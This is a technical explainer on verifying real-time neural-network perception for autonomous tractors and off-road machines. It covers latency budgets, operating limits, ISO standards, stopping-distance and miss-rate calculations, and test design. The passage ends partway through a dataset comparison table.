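# Verifying real-time neural networks on autonomous off-road and agricultural vehicles

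## Neural networks on driverless off-road machines, and what verifying them means

A driverless off-road machine is a tractor, field robot, dump truck or similar vehicle that works away from public roads with no driver on board. Satellite positioning usually keeps it on a planned path. Neural networks take over much of the driver's job of spotting people, animals, obstacles and ground the machine can cross. A neural network is a large formula containing millions of numbers, which engineers fit to labelled example images instead of setting by hand. Verifying such a machine means gathering enough evidence about the network and everything connected to it to justify running the machine without a driver on board.

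An example tractor drives at 3 m/s (about 11 km/h), takes ten pictures a second and reaches full braking 0.5 s after an obstacle appears. These values are assumed for illustration and do not describe a real product.

### From camera frame to brakes

Suppose a person steps out of the maize just after a camera exposure has begun. That exposure misses the person, and the next one starts up to 100 ms later. The sensor gathers light and sends out its pixels. Preprocessing software corrects the lens distortion and shrinks the image to the network's input size. The network then runs once on this input, which is called inference, and outputs boxes or pixel labels with a score for each. A tracker matches these with the results from the previous frame. Because a detection in a single frame is often a glint or a fence post, the tracker in this example reports an obstacle only after detecting it in two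 consecutive frames. Decision code checks whether the object is in or near the path and, if so, sends a stop command to the brakes over the vehicle's data bus. Real machines are wired in much the same way. In the tracked spraying robot of *Context-Aware Adaptive Pesticide Spraying for Agricultural Robots under Changing Weather and Terrain* (2026), one small computer handles perception and sends velocity commands to the drive base over such a bus.

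The half second might divide as follows (again, assumed values):

| Step | Time (ms) | Running total (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next exposure, worst case | 100 | 100 |
| Exposure and readout | 20 | 120 |
| Preprocessing | 10 | 130 |
| Inference | 40 | 170 |
| Postprocessing and tracking | 20 | 190 |
| Second frame, to confirm | 100 | 290 |
| Decision and stop command | 10 | 300 |
| Build-up of brake pressure | 200 | 500 |

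The tractor travels up to 1.5 m in those 500 ms, not counting braking distance. Inference takes 40 ms of that time. A network twice as fast would save 20 ms, while a tracker that waited for three frames instead of two would add 100 ms, or 30 cm of travel.

Measurements on real hardware show a similar gap between the time one component takes and the time the whole system takes. Ul Islam, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *Agibot*, timed a row-following network on a 4.6 kg field robot at 28 ms, but the complete navigation pipeline took 159 ms because the software also had to convert the picture to a bird's-eye view and work out a path from it. That is longer than the 100 ms between frames of a 10 Hz camera. In *Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition* (2026), the detector took 2.06 ms of the 9.73 ms needed to process each frame.

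Frame rates can also mislead because they do not measure how long each frame takes to process. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) reports a fruit-tracking system on a small embedded computer that handled 45 to 54 frames a second, with a network that took about 6 ms in isolation. Yet each frame took 121 to 156 ms to get from the video decoder to the tracker's output, because the pipeline worked on several frames at once. Dividing one second by 45 frames gives 22 ms, in which the example tractor moves 7 cm, but in 156 ms it moves 47 cm. Alves Ferreira Neto (2022), in *Visual-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning*, used the same method to calculate that a car at 30 km/h travels 39 cm per frame at 21 frames a second. This calculation gives the distance travelled during processing only if the computer finishes one frame before it starts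 the next, and it does not account for braking.

### The networks and the computers that run them

Object detection draws a box around each person, animal or vehicle. Segmentation labels every pixel, for instance as vegetation, road or mud. Deere's first driverless tractor used segmentation, and Robotics 24/7 quoted a company representative in 2022 as saying that the machine stops if it meets an object it does not recognise. Traversability estimation judges whether the vehicle can drive over a given patch of ground, and how difficult or risky that would be. The construction robot in *Robust 2D Traversability Mapping for Construction AMRs* (2026) builds its map by combining segmentation with the geometry from a lidar, a laser range scanner.

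Learned control gives the network the largest role, because it outputs the motion commands themselves, and there may be no intermediate list of detected objects for an engineer to check. Large models of this type are slow on embedded computers. *Offload or Overload* (2026), a study of mobile robots with arms, found that generating one batch of actions took about 144 ms on NVIDIA's Jetson Thor and 440 ms on the older Jetson AGX Orin. The Orin's time would use up nearly all of the example tractor's half second.

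Much of the published work runs on this Jetson family. *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices* (2026) lists 7 to 15 W for the Orin Nano and 15 to 60 W for the AGX Orin, and NVIDIA lists a maximum of 130 W for Thor. Small networks can run quickly on a few watts. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) measured 22.9 ms for a compact detector and 86.6 ms for the slowest model it compared, both on an Orin NX capped at 10 W. Ul Islam and colleagues measured 17 to 46 ms per network on an Orin Nano and on a Raspberry Pi with an accelerator chip. These computers drew 7.7 to 9.4 W, about a third of what the AGX Orin drew. They kept the AGX Orin anyway because it was the only one of these computers on which they had confirmed that all three of the robot's networks could run together.

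Most of these networks run too slowly without an accelerator. The lunar traversability network in *Evaluating Depth-Augmented Visual Features for Cross-Dataset Lunar Traversability Estimation* (2026) reached about 29 frames a second on an AGX Orin after the developers compiled it into an inference engine, the hardware-specific form of a network, but only about 0.2 frames a second on the same module's ordinary processor. Heavy models are slow even with an accelerator. *FLINT* (2026) cites a rate of 1.4 Hz on an AGX Orin for one off-road system, and at that rate the example tractor would travel more than 2 m between results.

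Data sheets are a poor guide to how fast a network will run. NVIDIA advertises up to 7.5 times more AI compute for Thor than for Orin, but in *Albireo* (2026) the same video detector ran only 2.2 times as fast on Thor, taking 50.9 ms a frame instead of 111.5 ms.

### Machines at work

U.S. Sugar runs five autonomous John Deere tractors, according to Power Progress' *Sugar producer deploys autonomous tractor fleet* (2026). The company describes this as the largest commercial use of autonomous tractors in the American sugar industry. The tractors use driving technology from the Utah firm Autonomous Solutions and work in the cane fields around the clock, and one operator at a command station oversees several at once.

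Deere also sells its own system for tillage. A Deere manager told AgriNews (2025) that the farmer takes the tractor to a field he has already mapped, sets the job and leaves. Farmers Hot Line reports that sixteen cameras on the cab roof view the area around the tractor and tool. The current generation has a perception range of 24 m, up from 16 m, according to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Unveils New Autonomous Machines*.

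Retrofit kits are spreading too. *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) describes a Kentucky grower who uses one to plant 2,000 acres. *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless* (Mark, 2026) covers an AGCO kit for simple field tasks. For vineyards and other specialty crops, Kubota has commercialised a narrow autonomous tractor with the firm Agtonomy (Power Progress, *Kubota unveils autonomous solution, concept robot*, 2026).

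Supervision mostly happens by phone. John Deere offers live video and an alert when the tractor senses an obstacle or a mechanical problem, and its technology chief, Jahmy Hindman, stressed in Mobility Engineering Technology's *CES 2025* that no teleoperator backs up the system. This matters for verification because a farmer with a phone can look at a stopped tractor and decide what to do, but he cannot prevent a collision that is half a second away. Stopping for a person is therefore a safety function, meaning one whose failure can directly raise the risk of injury, and the machine has to perform it alone. It may also have to do so without a signal. FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* lists poor rural coverage among the obstacles to adoption, along with the need for machines that stay safe when the connection drops. The construction equipment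 in John Deere (2026) also slows or stops by itself for a detected obstacle, but it is meant to support an operator.

### Meeting the specification, and having the right one

Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, while validation means checking whether the specification is right for the field. Suppose the example tractor's specification requires it to detect a standing adult in time to stop in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters. An encounter is one complete approach to a person or obstacle, however many camera frames it fills, and the miss rate is the share of encounters in which the machine fails to detect the object before the required stopping distance. The tractor passes its tests, but during the irrigation season a worker kneels over a leaking pipe, a posture nobody had considered. The verification was sound, yet the tractor is still dangerous. More tests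 with standing adults would not have revealed the problem, but someone who knows what people do in that field in July might have foreseen it.

Another distinction is between component faults and misjudgements. In a component fault, a part stops working as designed, as when a cable works loose, a memory cell flips, or the computer overheats and slows down. Engineers can cause such faults deliberately, and *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026) describes a small line-following robot built for such experiments. In a misjudgement, every part works as designed. The picture is sharp and the network runs on time, but it gives the person in the grass a score of 0.3 when the software requires 0.5.

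When the network overlooks a person, self-diagnosis finds no fault because nothing is broken. Duplication doesn't help much either. A second computer running the same network on the same picture will take over if the first one crashes, but it will overlook the same person. A tractor can therefore have excellent hardware reliability figures and still regularly miss people. The ISO standards treat hardware failures and missed detections as separate problems.

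### Why a field is hard

In some respects a field is easier for a driverless vehicle than a street. It has no lanes, traffic lights or right of way to interpret, and speeds are usually lower. Stopping also carries little risk. As the Deere representative told Robotics 24/7, nobody is going to run into the back of a tractor that halts. But stopping whenever in doubt causes false stops, where nothing dangerous is present. Each one makes somebody check a phone or cross a field, and a farmer who has cleared many alerts caused by shadows may well clear the next one without looking closely.

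Other conditions are harder than on the road. Crops hide people up to the shoulders, or entirely if they sit down. The ground changes from one week to the next, and the tractor changes it further with every pass. The implement behind the tractor swings out in turns, blocks part of the view and throws up dust. Evidence from road cars does not carry over, either. Segmentation networks trained on paved city streets performed poorly when Alves Ferreira Neto tested them on unpaved and off-road scenes.

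The most fundamental problem is that nobody can write an exact specification of "person in tall grass". An engineer can state the pressure, time and tolerance for a brake valve, but a colour picture of 1280 by 720 pixels consists of about 2.8 million numbers, and no known rule picks out the combinations that contain a person. It is also unclear how much of the person has to show, and whether a hat or one hand is enough. Developers therefore supply labelled pictures, which in effect become the specification of what a person looks like. Engineers can still specify distances, speeds and permitted miss rates exactly. Checking whether the labelled pictures resemble conditions in the field is part of validation.

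Embedded accelerators are also hard to time. The traversability pipeline in *Robust 2D Traversability Mapping for Construction AMRs* had to update every 100 ms. Its mean computing time stayed below that limit, but its slowest runs did not, even though the measurement excluded the time that modules spent waiting for each other. The frame rates in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) are also optimistic, and the paper presents them as upper bounds because the network did not share the computer with other software during the test. An average doesn't show how long the slowest frame can take, so bounding the worst case requires separate methods.

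The seasons also limit when teams can collect data. A crop flowers for perhaps two weeks, and a team that misses them waits a year. Some conditions and objects are so rare that the data hardly contain them. The network in *Robust 2D Traversability Mapping for Construction AMRs* scored 0.953 for sky but only 0.188 for wet mud, which can trap a vehicle, on a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the correct labels. Alves Ferreira Neto left animals out of the experiments because the dataset of almost 12,000 images contained too few of them.

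### What a clean test record proves

Hindman said in Vision Systems Design that Deere's customers demand safety at least as good as with someone in the operator's seat. To test whether a machine is that safe, somebody has to express the required level of safety as a number and then work out how many trials it takes to verify it.

Let p be the true, unknown miss rate. The chance of getting through one encounter without a miss is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)^n. Now look for the value of p at which such a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

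(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n encounters without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 3/n, which is often called the rule of three. The bound is 1% after 300 such encounters, and reaching one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. The true rate may be far lower, but if it were higher than 3/n, a run of n encounters without a miss would occur less than 5% of the time.

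All of this assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that, given the true miss rate, the result of one trial carries no information about the result of the next. Camera frames are far from independent, because if the network misses a brown coat against brown stubble in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next one too. The example tractor takes 8 s to reach a person 24 m away, and its camera records 80 frames in that time. Forty approaches yield 3,200 frames, and treating each frame as an independent trial would give a bound of 3/3,200, or about 0.1%. The forty encounters support a bound of only about 7%, which is some eighty times higher.

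Even forty may be too high a count if the team drove at the same dummy, in the same coat, on the same afternoon, because those trials show very little about anything but that dummy in that light. The trials also have to come from the conditions in which the tractor will work, in roughly the proportions in which it will meet them. Otherwise, the p in the formula is only the miss rate on the test ground. The software has to stay the same throughout, since a retrained network has a new p. A team that patches the network after a failure and restarts the count has to keep the failed run in the record. Fleet records from working farms meet each of these conditions only loosely.

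## Setting the operating limits and the safety requirements

Test results apply only to the conditions in which the team collected them, so someone has to write those conditions down before testing starts. These operating limits are the conditions of terrain, weather, light, crop, speed and task in which the machine may run without a driver. They are also called the operational design domain (ODD), a term that comes from road vehicles.

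An operating limit that a tester can check needs a quantity, a threshold, a way of measuring and a response. "Do not use in poor visibility" is useless because two people at the same field gate can disagree about whether the tractor is breaking it. "Visibility of at least 50 m" is better, but it leaves out who measures the visibility and what the tractor does when it drops to 40 m.

### The Agricultural ODD

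*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for writing such limits for farm machines. It starts from schemes for road vehicles but finds that these leave out too much. Farm machines have unusual shapes, and a trailed sprayer can be more than 48 m wide. The machines also change the field as they work, which the road schemes cannot adequately describe.

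Their description has four categories. Scenery covers static things such as soil, crop and the field. Environment covers weather, light, dust and network coverage. Dynamic objects are anything that can move, including people and animals. Process is the work, written as a starting state, a trigger and an end state. For example, crop height goes from 70 cm to 20 cm when the crop meets a cutter bar. Developers fill in the categories using the function's requirements, the system's capabilities and the results of the hazard analysis.

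Each entry is either restrictive, meaning that anything the document does not list is outside the limits, or permissive, meaning that anything it does not exclude is inside. The tractor is equally dangerous to the worker kneeling over the leaking pipe under either kind of entry, but the manufacturer's obligations differ. If the limits restrictively list "standing adults", she is outside them, so the manufacturer, who has never claimed that the tractor will detect her, does not have to test for it. If they permissively list "humans", she is inside, and the manufacturer has to show by testing that the tractor will detect her.

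Felske and colleagues combine restrictive and permissive rules, because a fully restrictive document would be endless and a fully permissive one would allow too much. The document as a whole is restrictive, so it excludes any category it doesn't mention. Once it mentions a category, it includes every variety of that category unless a more detailed entry narrows it. For example, "tractors" includes every tractor, "green tractors" includes only the green ones, and a further entry can limit these to green tractors under 200 kW.

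The team checks the limits by writing scenarios and comparing them with the document. Felske and colleagues build the scenarios from seven layers. The first six come from PEGASUS, a project on automated road driving, and the seventh is their own addition.

| Layer | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shape and state of the ground | Rectangular stubble field |
| 2 | Infrastructure and surroundings | Woods around the field |
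| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Construction site at the edge |
| 4 | Objects | Pedestrian, cow, other tractor |
| 5 | Weather and light | Dusk, fog |
| 6 | Digital information | Planned route |
| 7 | Work process | Cultivating |

When a scenario crosses a restrictive limit, the team changes either the scenario or the limit. When no scenario covers part of the permitted range, the team writes more scenarios or narrows the limits to exclude that part.

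The paper's first example is a tractor that cultivates stubble up to 15 cm high, anywhere in Europe, day and night, as long as no rain, snow or hail is falling. It has to detect people but no other objects. After considering a scenario in the Austrian foothills, the team limits the slope to 10%. In another scenario, a pedestrian crosses a snow-covered field. The original wording allowed such fields because it ruled out only falling snow, so the team excludes snow-covered and frozen ground. Dense fog on a Danish field leads the team to set the 50 m visibility limit. Finally, the team narrows the permitted area from Europe to Germany, because collecting data on every European condition would be too complex.

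The operating limits in the second example, a wheat harvest, initially allow people in the field only inside a machine. The scenarios then include a pedestrian with a dog and a group of spectators, some with umbrellas. Felske and colleagues conclude that nobody can effectively keep people out, so they add humans to the limits. This is the right decision, because a "no people present" limit would make the safety analysis much shorter but wouldn't stop people from entering the field.

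The method is weakest in its rule for when to stop, because the limits count as verified once nobody can think of another scenario that would change them. The result therefore depends on who takes part. Software engineers may run out of scenarios well before someone who repairs irrigation pipes would. Both examples are also invented and, as Felske and colleagues acknowledge, highly simplified, so it is still unclear how well the method would work on a production machine.

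### How mines and armies do it

Felske and colleagues also review two off-road schemes from outside farming. The mining industry's Earth Moving Equipment Safety Round Table starts from unwanted events, such as a vehicle hitting a person, and draws storyboards of how they happen: one vehicle tailgating another, a blind approach, a pedestrian walking into the work area. Each storyboard describes how the system should behave, how it might fail and which site conditions matter. A tester could stage most of the storyboards with little further work, which is an advantage over a table of attributes.

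NATO's guidance for vehicle mobility models, AMSP-06, uses probabilities instead of fixed limits. The model estimates how likely a given vehicle is to cross the terrain, based on soil strength, moisture, slope and vegetation on a map grid. It can also label terrain data as measured, inferred or notional. Farm limits could use the same labels, since a surveyed slope is more reliable than a soil moisture value guessed from last week's rain.

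### Limits the machine cannot sense

The cultivation example also excludes people 2 m tall or more, because the hypothetical detection software might mistake them for trees. This exclusion cannot work in practice, because farmers will not measure visitors and the network cannot report a tall person it has mistaken for a tree. The tractor would then keep operating outside its limits without anyone knowing.

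Asking of every limit who or what will notice a breach exposes such cases early. For the example tractor the answers might look like this (assumed values, some of them borrowed from Felske and colleagues):

| Limit | Who or what checks it | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up to 3 m/s | Wheel sensors, continuously | Software caps the speed |
| Slope up to 10° | Field map before the job, tilt sensor during it | Refuse the job, or stop |
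| Stubble up to 15 cm | Farmer, before the job | Do not start |
| Visibility at least 50 m | Camera, from the contrast of marker posts at known distances | Stop and alert the farmer |
| Tyre friction at least 0.4 | Brake test at the start and after rain | Do not start |
| Nobody over 2 m tall | Nothing | None |

The last row has to be removed, and the developers have to make the network detect tall people. The friction row is only partly satisfactory, because a brake test at the gate gives little information about friction in a wet hollow at the far end of the field.

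### From hazard to requirement

In the risk assessment, the team lists the hazards that remain within those limits, estimates how severe and how probable each one is, and decides which it has to reduce. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for a robot that treats strawberries with ultraviolet light. A worker approaches from the side while the robot is at the end of a row. The robot detects the worker only at less than 3.6 m and switches the lamp off too late. The paper rates the severity as critical and the occurrence as probable. An entry like this is easy to turn into a requirement because it already includes a distance.

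The main reference for farm machines is the ISO 18497 series, *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024). Part 1 covers general design principles and vocabulary, part 2 obstacle protection, part 3 working areas, and part 4 test methods. The series does not apply to forestry or to driving on public roads.

In part 2, ISO requires manufacturers to prevent missed detections, late detections, misclassifications and errors in a person's location. The typical causes it lists include crops or dust hiding the person, low sun blinding the camera, clothing that matches the background, other programs on the same processor delaying the result, and poor training that leaves the model unable to interpret the scene. ISO adds that no sensing technology works perfectly in all conditions, and that both manufacturer and operator need to know the limitations. Manufacturers must also restrict any adjustment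 of the system outside the operational limits they have defined.

Part 2 requires that missed detections be prevented but sets no permitted miss rate. An annex on detection performance is informative, so its advice is optional. ISO leaves the details to standards for particular machines, where these exist. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to work out a permitted miss rate from its own risk assessment.

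Part 3 covers the systems that keep a machine from unintentionally leaving its autonomous operating zone. It does not cover the zone itself. According to the draft, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2022), this exclusion can include the zone's location, its physical or virtual boundaries and the risks of its layout. A tractor can therefore satisfy part 3 by staying inside its boundary, even if that boundary crosses a footpath.

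Part 2 also has an annex on warning zones and hazard zones. The machine can hurt someone in the hazard zone, and the warning zone around it leaves time to act. The strawberry robot's hazard zone extends 3 m from the machine, and its warning zone extends from 3 to 7 m. Fixed distances suit the robot's lamp because its harm depends on distance and exposure time. A tractor's hazard zone extends to its stopping distance, so it grows with speed and slope.

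### What a performance level covers

Machinery safety standards use performance levels, from a (lowest) to e (highest), to express how reliably a control system must carry out a safety function. ISO 13849, for machinery in general, ties each level to a probability of dangerous failure per hour. ISO 25119, its counterpart for tractors and farm machinery, bases the required level on how severe the injury would be, how often people are in danger and how well they could avoid harm. ISO 18497 refers to both.

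Level d in ISO 13849 allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours, which is one in 1,000 years if the example tractor works 1,000 hours a year. If the tractor meets a person in its path 20 times a year and its network misses 5% of them, that is one miss a year. The failure rate behind level d doesn't include these misses, because they are misjudgements rather than component faults.

ISO's list of causes in part 2 mixes the two kinds of problem. A performance level covers an erratic power supply and electromagnetic interference, but not a person hidden in tall crop. Following the software development rules in the standards for control systems should reduce programming errors, but it doesn't establish a detection rate. *Designing a perception system for safe autonomous operations in agriculture* (2019) aimed for a system that could reach at least the lowest performance level, which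 doesn't specify how many people the system may overlook. The example tractor needs a performance level for the chain from camera to brakes and a separate requirement for perception's miss rate.

### Working out the stopping distance

The miss rate only makes sense at a distance, and the distance follows from how the tractor brakes. A vehicle at speed v first travels for the reaction time t at full speed. It then slows at a constant rate a, which takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2. The total is

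d = vt + v²/(2a).

Downhill, the available deceleration is

a = g(μ cos θ − sin θ),

where g is 9.81 m/s², θ is the angle of the slope and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and ground. The cosine appears because a slope presses the tyres less firmly against the ground, and the sine is the pull of gravity down the hill.

With an assumed μ of 0.4, a is 3.92 m/s² on flat ground. At 3 m/s, the example tractor travels 1.5 m during its half-second reaction time and another 1.15 m while braking, for a total of about 2.7 m. On a 10° downhill slope, a falls to 2.16 m/s² and the total rises to about 3.6 m. The table also includes a faster vehicle with the same reaction time and grip.

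| Speed | Flat | 10% slope (5.7°) | 10° slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 2.65 m | 3.0 m | 3.6 m |
| 10 m/s | 17.7 m | 22.1 m | 28.1 m |

Mistaking a 10° slope for a 10% slope underestimates the stopping distance by half a metre at 3 m/s and by 6 m at 10 m/s. At the higher speed, braking accounts for most of the stopping distance, so a faster computer shortens it relatively little. The 28.1 m needed to stop at that speed exceeds the 24 m perception range of Deere's current system. Even with no safety margin, a vehicle with that range and these brakes would have to stay below about 9 m/s on the slope.

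Stopping distance downhill depends strongly on friction. If μ drops from 0.4 to 0.2 on the 10° slope, gravity cancels almost all the braking force, and the example tractor needs 21 m to stop instead of 3.6 m. Even with μ at 0.4, the brakes can no longer slow the tractor once the slope reaches about 22°.

The calculation leaves out the towed load. An implement that weighs as much as the tractor and has no brakes of its own halves the braking force per tonne, which again gives about 21 m on the 10° slope. Tines in the soil add drag and shorten this distance considerably, but the tractor lifts them to turn at the end of each pass.

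The formula also assumes that the person stands still. Stopping on the 10° slope takes 1.9 s, and someone walking towards the tractor at an assumed 1.6 m/s covers 3 m in that time. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) covers how far safeguards must be from a hazard when a person approaches it, for machinery in general. The formula also contains no safety margin, and it gives the distance from the front of the tractor, while the camera may be on the cab roof.

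### A miss rate at a distance

Adding these items for the example tractor, without an unbraked implement, gives:

| Item (assumed values) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|
| Stopping on a 10° slope | 3.6 |
| Person walking towards the tractor | 3.0 |
| Safety margin | 1.0 |
| Camera's distance behind the front of the tractor | 2.4 |
| Total | 10.0 |

The tractor should therefore detect a person before they come within 10 m of the camera. This limit is slightly cautious because the half second already includes the 300 ms between the person appearing and the stop command.

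How often it may fail depends on how often people get in the way. Suppose 20 encounters a year, and suppose that in one of every ten the person doesn't step aside. If the manufacturer accepts one collision in 500 years of operation, the permitted miss rate is

(1/500) / (20 × 0.1) = 0.001,

or one in 1,000 encounters. In a fleet of 500 tractors that is one person struck every year, which many people would consider far too many. The calculation at least makes the manufacturer state the figure. It also connects the miss rate to the operating limits, because on a farm where pickers work alongside the tractor and cause 200 encounters a year, the same target requires one miss in 10,000.

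The requirement might then be one that a tester can check by counting: in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters at up to 3 m/s and within the operating limits, the tractor detects a person in any posture before they are within 10 m of the camera.

Many specifications instead require a score such as "at least 95% accuracy", often because a published detector scored 95% on a benchmark, a public collection of labelled pictures. Such a score averages over all the people in the pictures, near and far. One detector might find 98% of them but miss mostly people kneeling 8 to 12 m away, while another finds only 90% but misses only people more than 30 m away. The second detector scores lower but is much safer for this tractor, which has another 20 m in which to find the people it missed.

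Even with a perfect network, a tractor travelling at 3 m/s cannot stop in time if standing maize hides a person until they step out 2 m ahead. On the 10° slope, the tractor would have to travel at about 2 m/s to stop in time, even if the person then stood still. The remedy is to set a lower speed limit next to standing crops or to exclude such fields from the operating limits.

### A better detector or better warnings

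The permitted miss rate above relied on a guess about how often people step aside. Instead of improving the detector, a manufacturer could try to get people to step aside more often by adding lights and sirens. Adam and colleagues compared the two approaches for the strawberry robot, whose lamps control mildew but harm the eyes.

They modelled the situation as three state machines, which are diagrams of the states something can be in and the probabilities of moving between them. One tracks the person, who is out of range, in the green zone (beyond 7 m), in the yellow zone (3 to 7 m) or in the red zone (under 3 m). Another tracks the robot, which drives along a row, changes rows or pauses, and spends ten times as long driving along rows as changing them. The third tracks the detector, which has either found the person in the green or yellow zone or found nobody. Software translated the diagrams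 into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates exact probabilities by working through every possible sequence of states instead of simulating a sample of them. They used it to calculate how likely the person is to be in the red zone while the robot changes rows, which they count as an injury.

The good detector finds a person with a probability of 0.99 in both the yellow and green zones. The ordinary detector's probability is 0.7 in the yellow zone and 0.4 in the green, and a broken detector finds nobody. A determined visitor always moves closer. A risk-aware person enters the green zone with a probability of 0.5, the yellow zone with 0.5 and the red zone with 0.3. For a less aware person, these probabilities are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5.

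Without a working detector, the probability of injury was above 0.1. The ordinary detector cut the risk by a factor of 10 and the good one by a factor of 100. Greater awareness also helped, but Adam and colleagues found that it did not reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

All these probabilities are assumptions, and nobody measured them on a robot or in a strawberry tunnel. The hundredfold reduction in risk from the detector follows almost directly from the assumption that it misses one person in a hundred. The model represents the warning system only by assuming that people are less likely to approach, so the study cannot show how much a siren changes what people do. Its comparison is most convincing for the determined visitor, who ignores every warning, because only the detector can then prevent the injury.

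Adam and colleagues equate the factors of 10 and 100 with safety integrity levels 1 and 2, grades from the general functional-safety standard IEC 61508 that resemble performance levels. This goes too far because a safety integrity level also requires evidence about hardware failures and about how the developers built the software, which a detection probability of 0.99 does not provide. The model is useful early in a design, when a team is deciding where to spend money and can try different values in an afternoon. Before the 0.99 can go into a safety requirement, someone has to measure it in the field at the relevant distances.

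## Measuring perception across terrain, weather and crops

A measured detection rate depends on which people the team filmed, in what light and against what background. The operating limits list most of these conditions, so the team can start building the test set from them.

### Dividing the limits into cells

The team first picks the factors most likely to affect perception and splits each into a few states. For the example tractor, these might be light (day, low sun, dusk, night), air (clear, dust, fog with at least 50 m visibility), posture (standing, kneeling, lying) and cover (in the open, partly hidden, mostly hidden). Each combination of states is a cell, so there are 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 cells. Adding another factor with three states would triple that number.

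Software testers handle this growth by covering pairs. They choose the combinations so that every state of one factor occurs at least once with every state of each other factor. Here twelve cells are enough:

| | Clear air | Dust | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Standing, in the open | Kneeling, partly hidden | Lying, mostly hidden |
| Low sun | Kneeling, mostly hidden | Lying, in the open | Standing, partly hidden |
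| Dusk | Lying, partly hidden | Standing, mostly hidden | Kneeling, in the open |
| Night | Standing, mostly hidden | Kneeling, in the open | Lying, partly hidden |

Pairs matter because two conditions that each do little harm alone can do a lot together, as dust and darkness did in an experiment described below. The table still leaves out 96 cells, including a mostly hidden person lying in dust at night. The team should add any cell flagged in the risk assessment, such as a worker kneeling over a leaking pipe in low sun.

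### Situation coverage

Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) propose a similar method for a road vehicle's camera in their position paper, *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, but do not test it on a detector. They first list the factors that degrade a camera image, in five groups: manufacturing variation, ageing, usage, environment and interaction with the rest of the vehicle. They exclude factors that only slow or interrupt the stream of frames, because these don't change the content of each image. They give each remaining factor two or three states, and experts note which factors tend to occur together, such as lens scratches and obstructions.

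The usage group has six factors, including dirt on the lens, and 144 possible combinations. Removing the implausible ones leaves 108 rows. The other four grids have 72, 36, 12 and 24 rows. The grids are this small because the method combines factors only within a group, so a dirty lens and low light never appear in the same row. Crossing all five grids would produce about 80.6 million rows. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of which to test first to future work.

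Most usefully, the proposal has each requirement specify the rows in which it must hold. For the example tractor, the requirement "detects a person before they are within 10 m" would gain the condition "with a lightly scratched lens and no dirt on it", so a tester would know which lens to fit.

A coverage figure is the share of cells in which the team has run a test. It counts tests whether or not the network passed them, so a detector that misses everyone at night can have 100% coverage. A cell tested with one photograph counts the same as a cell tested with 300 encounters. The figure also excludes any factor that isn't listed, and Shahbeigi and colleagues don't list the surface reflections that make ghost images. They also define a "low" scratch as one that perception can tolerate, which is what the test should find out. Defining it by width in millimetres would avoid this circularity.

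### Keeping training data out of the test

A network does better on images it was trained on, and on close copies of them, than on new ones. The example tractor moves 30 cm between frames, so consecutive frames look much alike. If software assigns frames to training and testing at random, frame 17 of an approach may end up in the training set and frame 18 in the test set. Because of this overlap, called leakage, the test score partly measures what the network has memorized.

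For *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017), Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) built a dataset of people in orchards. They filmed each person in one outfit through a series of poses and put each series entirely into the training, validation or test set. They didn't use the test set until they had finished tuning, because repeatedly adjusting a network after seeing its test score ends up fitting the network to the test set.

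The dataset's two orchards, one of oranges and one of apples, both appear in the training, validation and test sets, so the main score measures performance on new recordings from familiar orchards. To test performance in an unfamiliar orchard, the researchers trained the same detector on one crop and tested it on the other. The score is the share of labelled people the detector finds, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates and of thresholds for how closely its box must fit.

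| Training images | Score on apples | Score on oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Both crops | 65.8 | 59.1 |
| Apples only | 61.1 | 41.9 |
| Oranges only | 43.4 | 52.0 |

A manufacturer that tested only on its training crop would have overestimated performance on the other crop by about 19 points after training on apples and about 9 points after training on oranges. Adding pictures of city pedestrians to the training set lowered the overall score from 59.4 to 57.0.

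Which data to hold out from training depends on the claim being tested. For a tractor that will stay on one farm, holding out separate days may be enough to support a claim about next week. A claim about farms the tractor has never visited requires holding out whole farms, and a claim about next year requires holding out a season. For a weeding rover, *Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers* (2026) held out a crop, training on nine sequences from rapeseed and testing on five more from rapeseed and thirteen from maize. All the sequences came from one locality in France, so the results are weak evidence of performance on other soils.

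### What the public datasets contain

Few teams can film every combination of terrain, weather and crop themselves, so public datasets are an appealing alternative. The largest in this comparison is ORAD-3D, which Min, Mei and colleagues (2025) recorded in China and describe in *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving*. *The GOOSE Dataset for Perception in Unstructured Environments* (2023) describes a German dataset, and *RELLIS-3D Dataset* (2020) covers recordings from a mobile robot. The farming datasets are NREC's, recorded in orchards, and *FieldSAFE* (Kragh, Christiansen and colleagues, 2017), recorded in a Danish field.

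| Dataset | Size | Season and weather | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORAD-3D | 57,808 frames from 145 drives of about 100 m | Winter to summer; 41% sun, 26% rain, 25% fog, 8% snow | Safe road, edges, puddles, rocks, vehicles, pedestrians |
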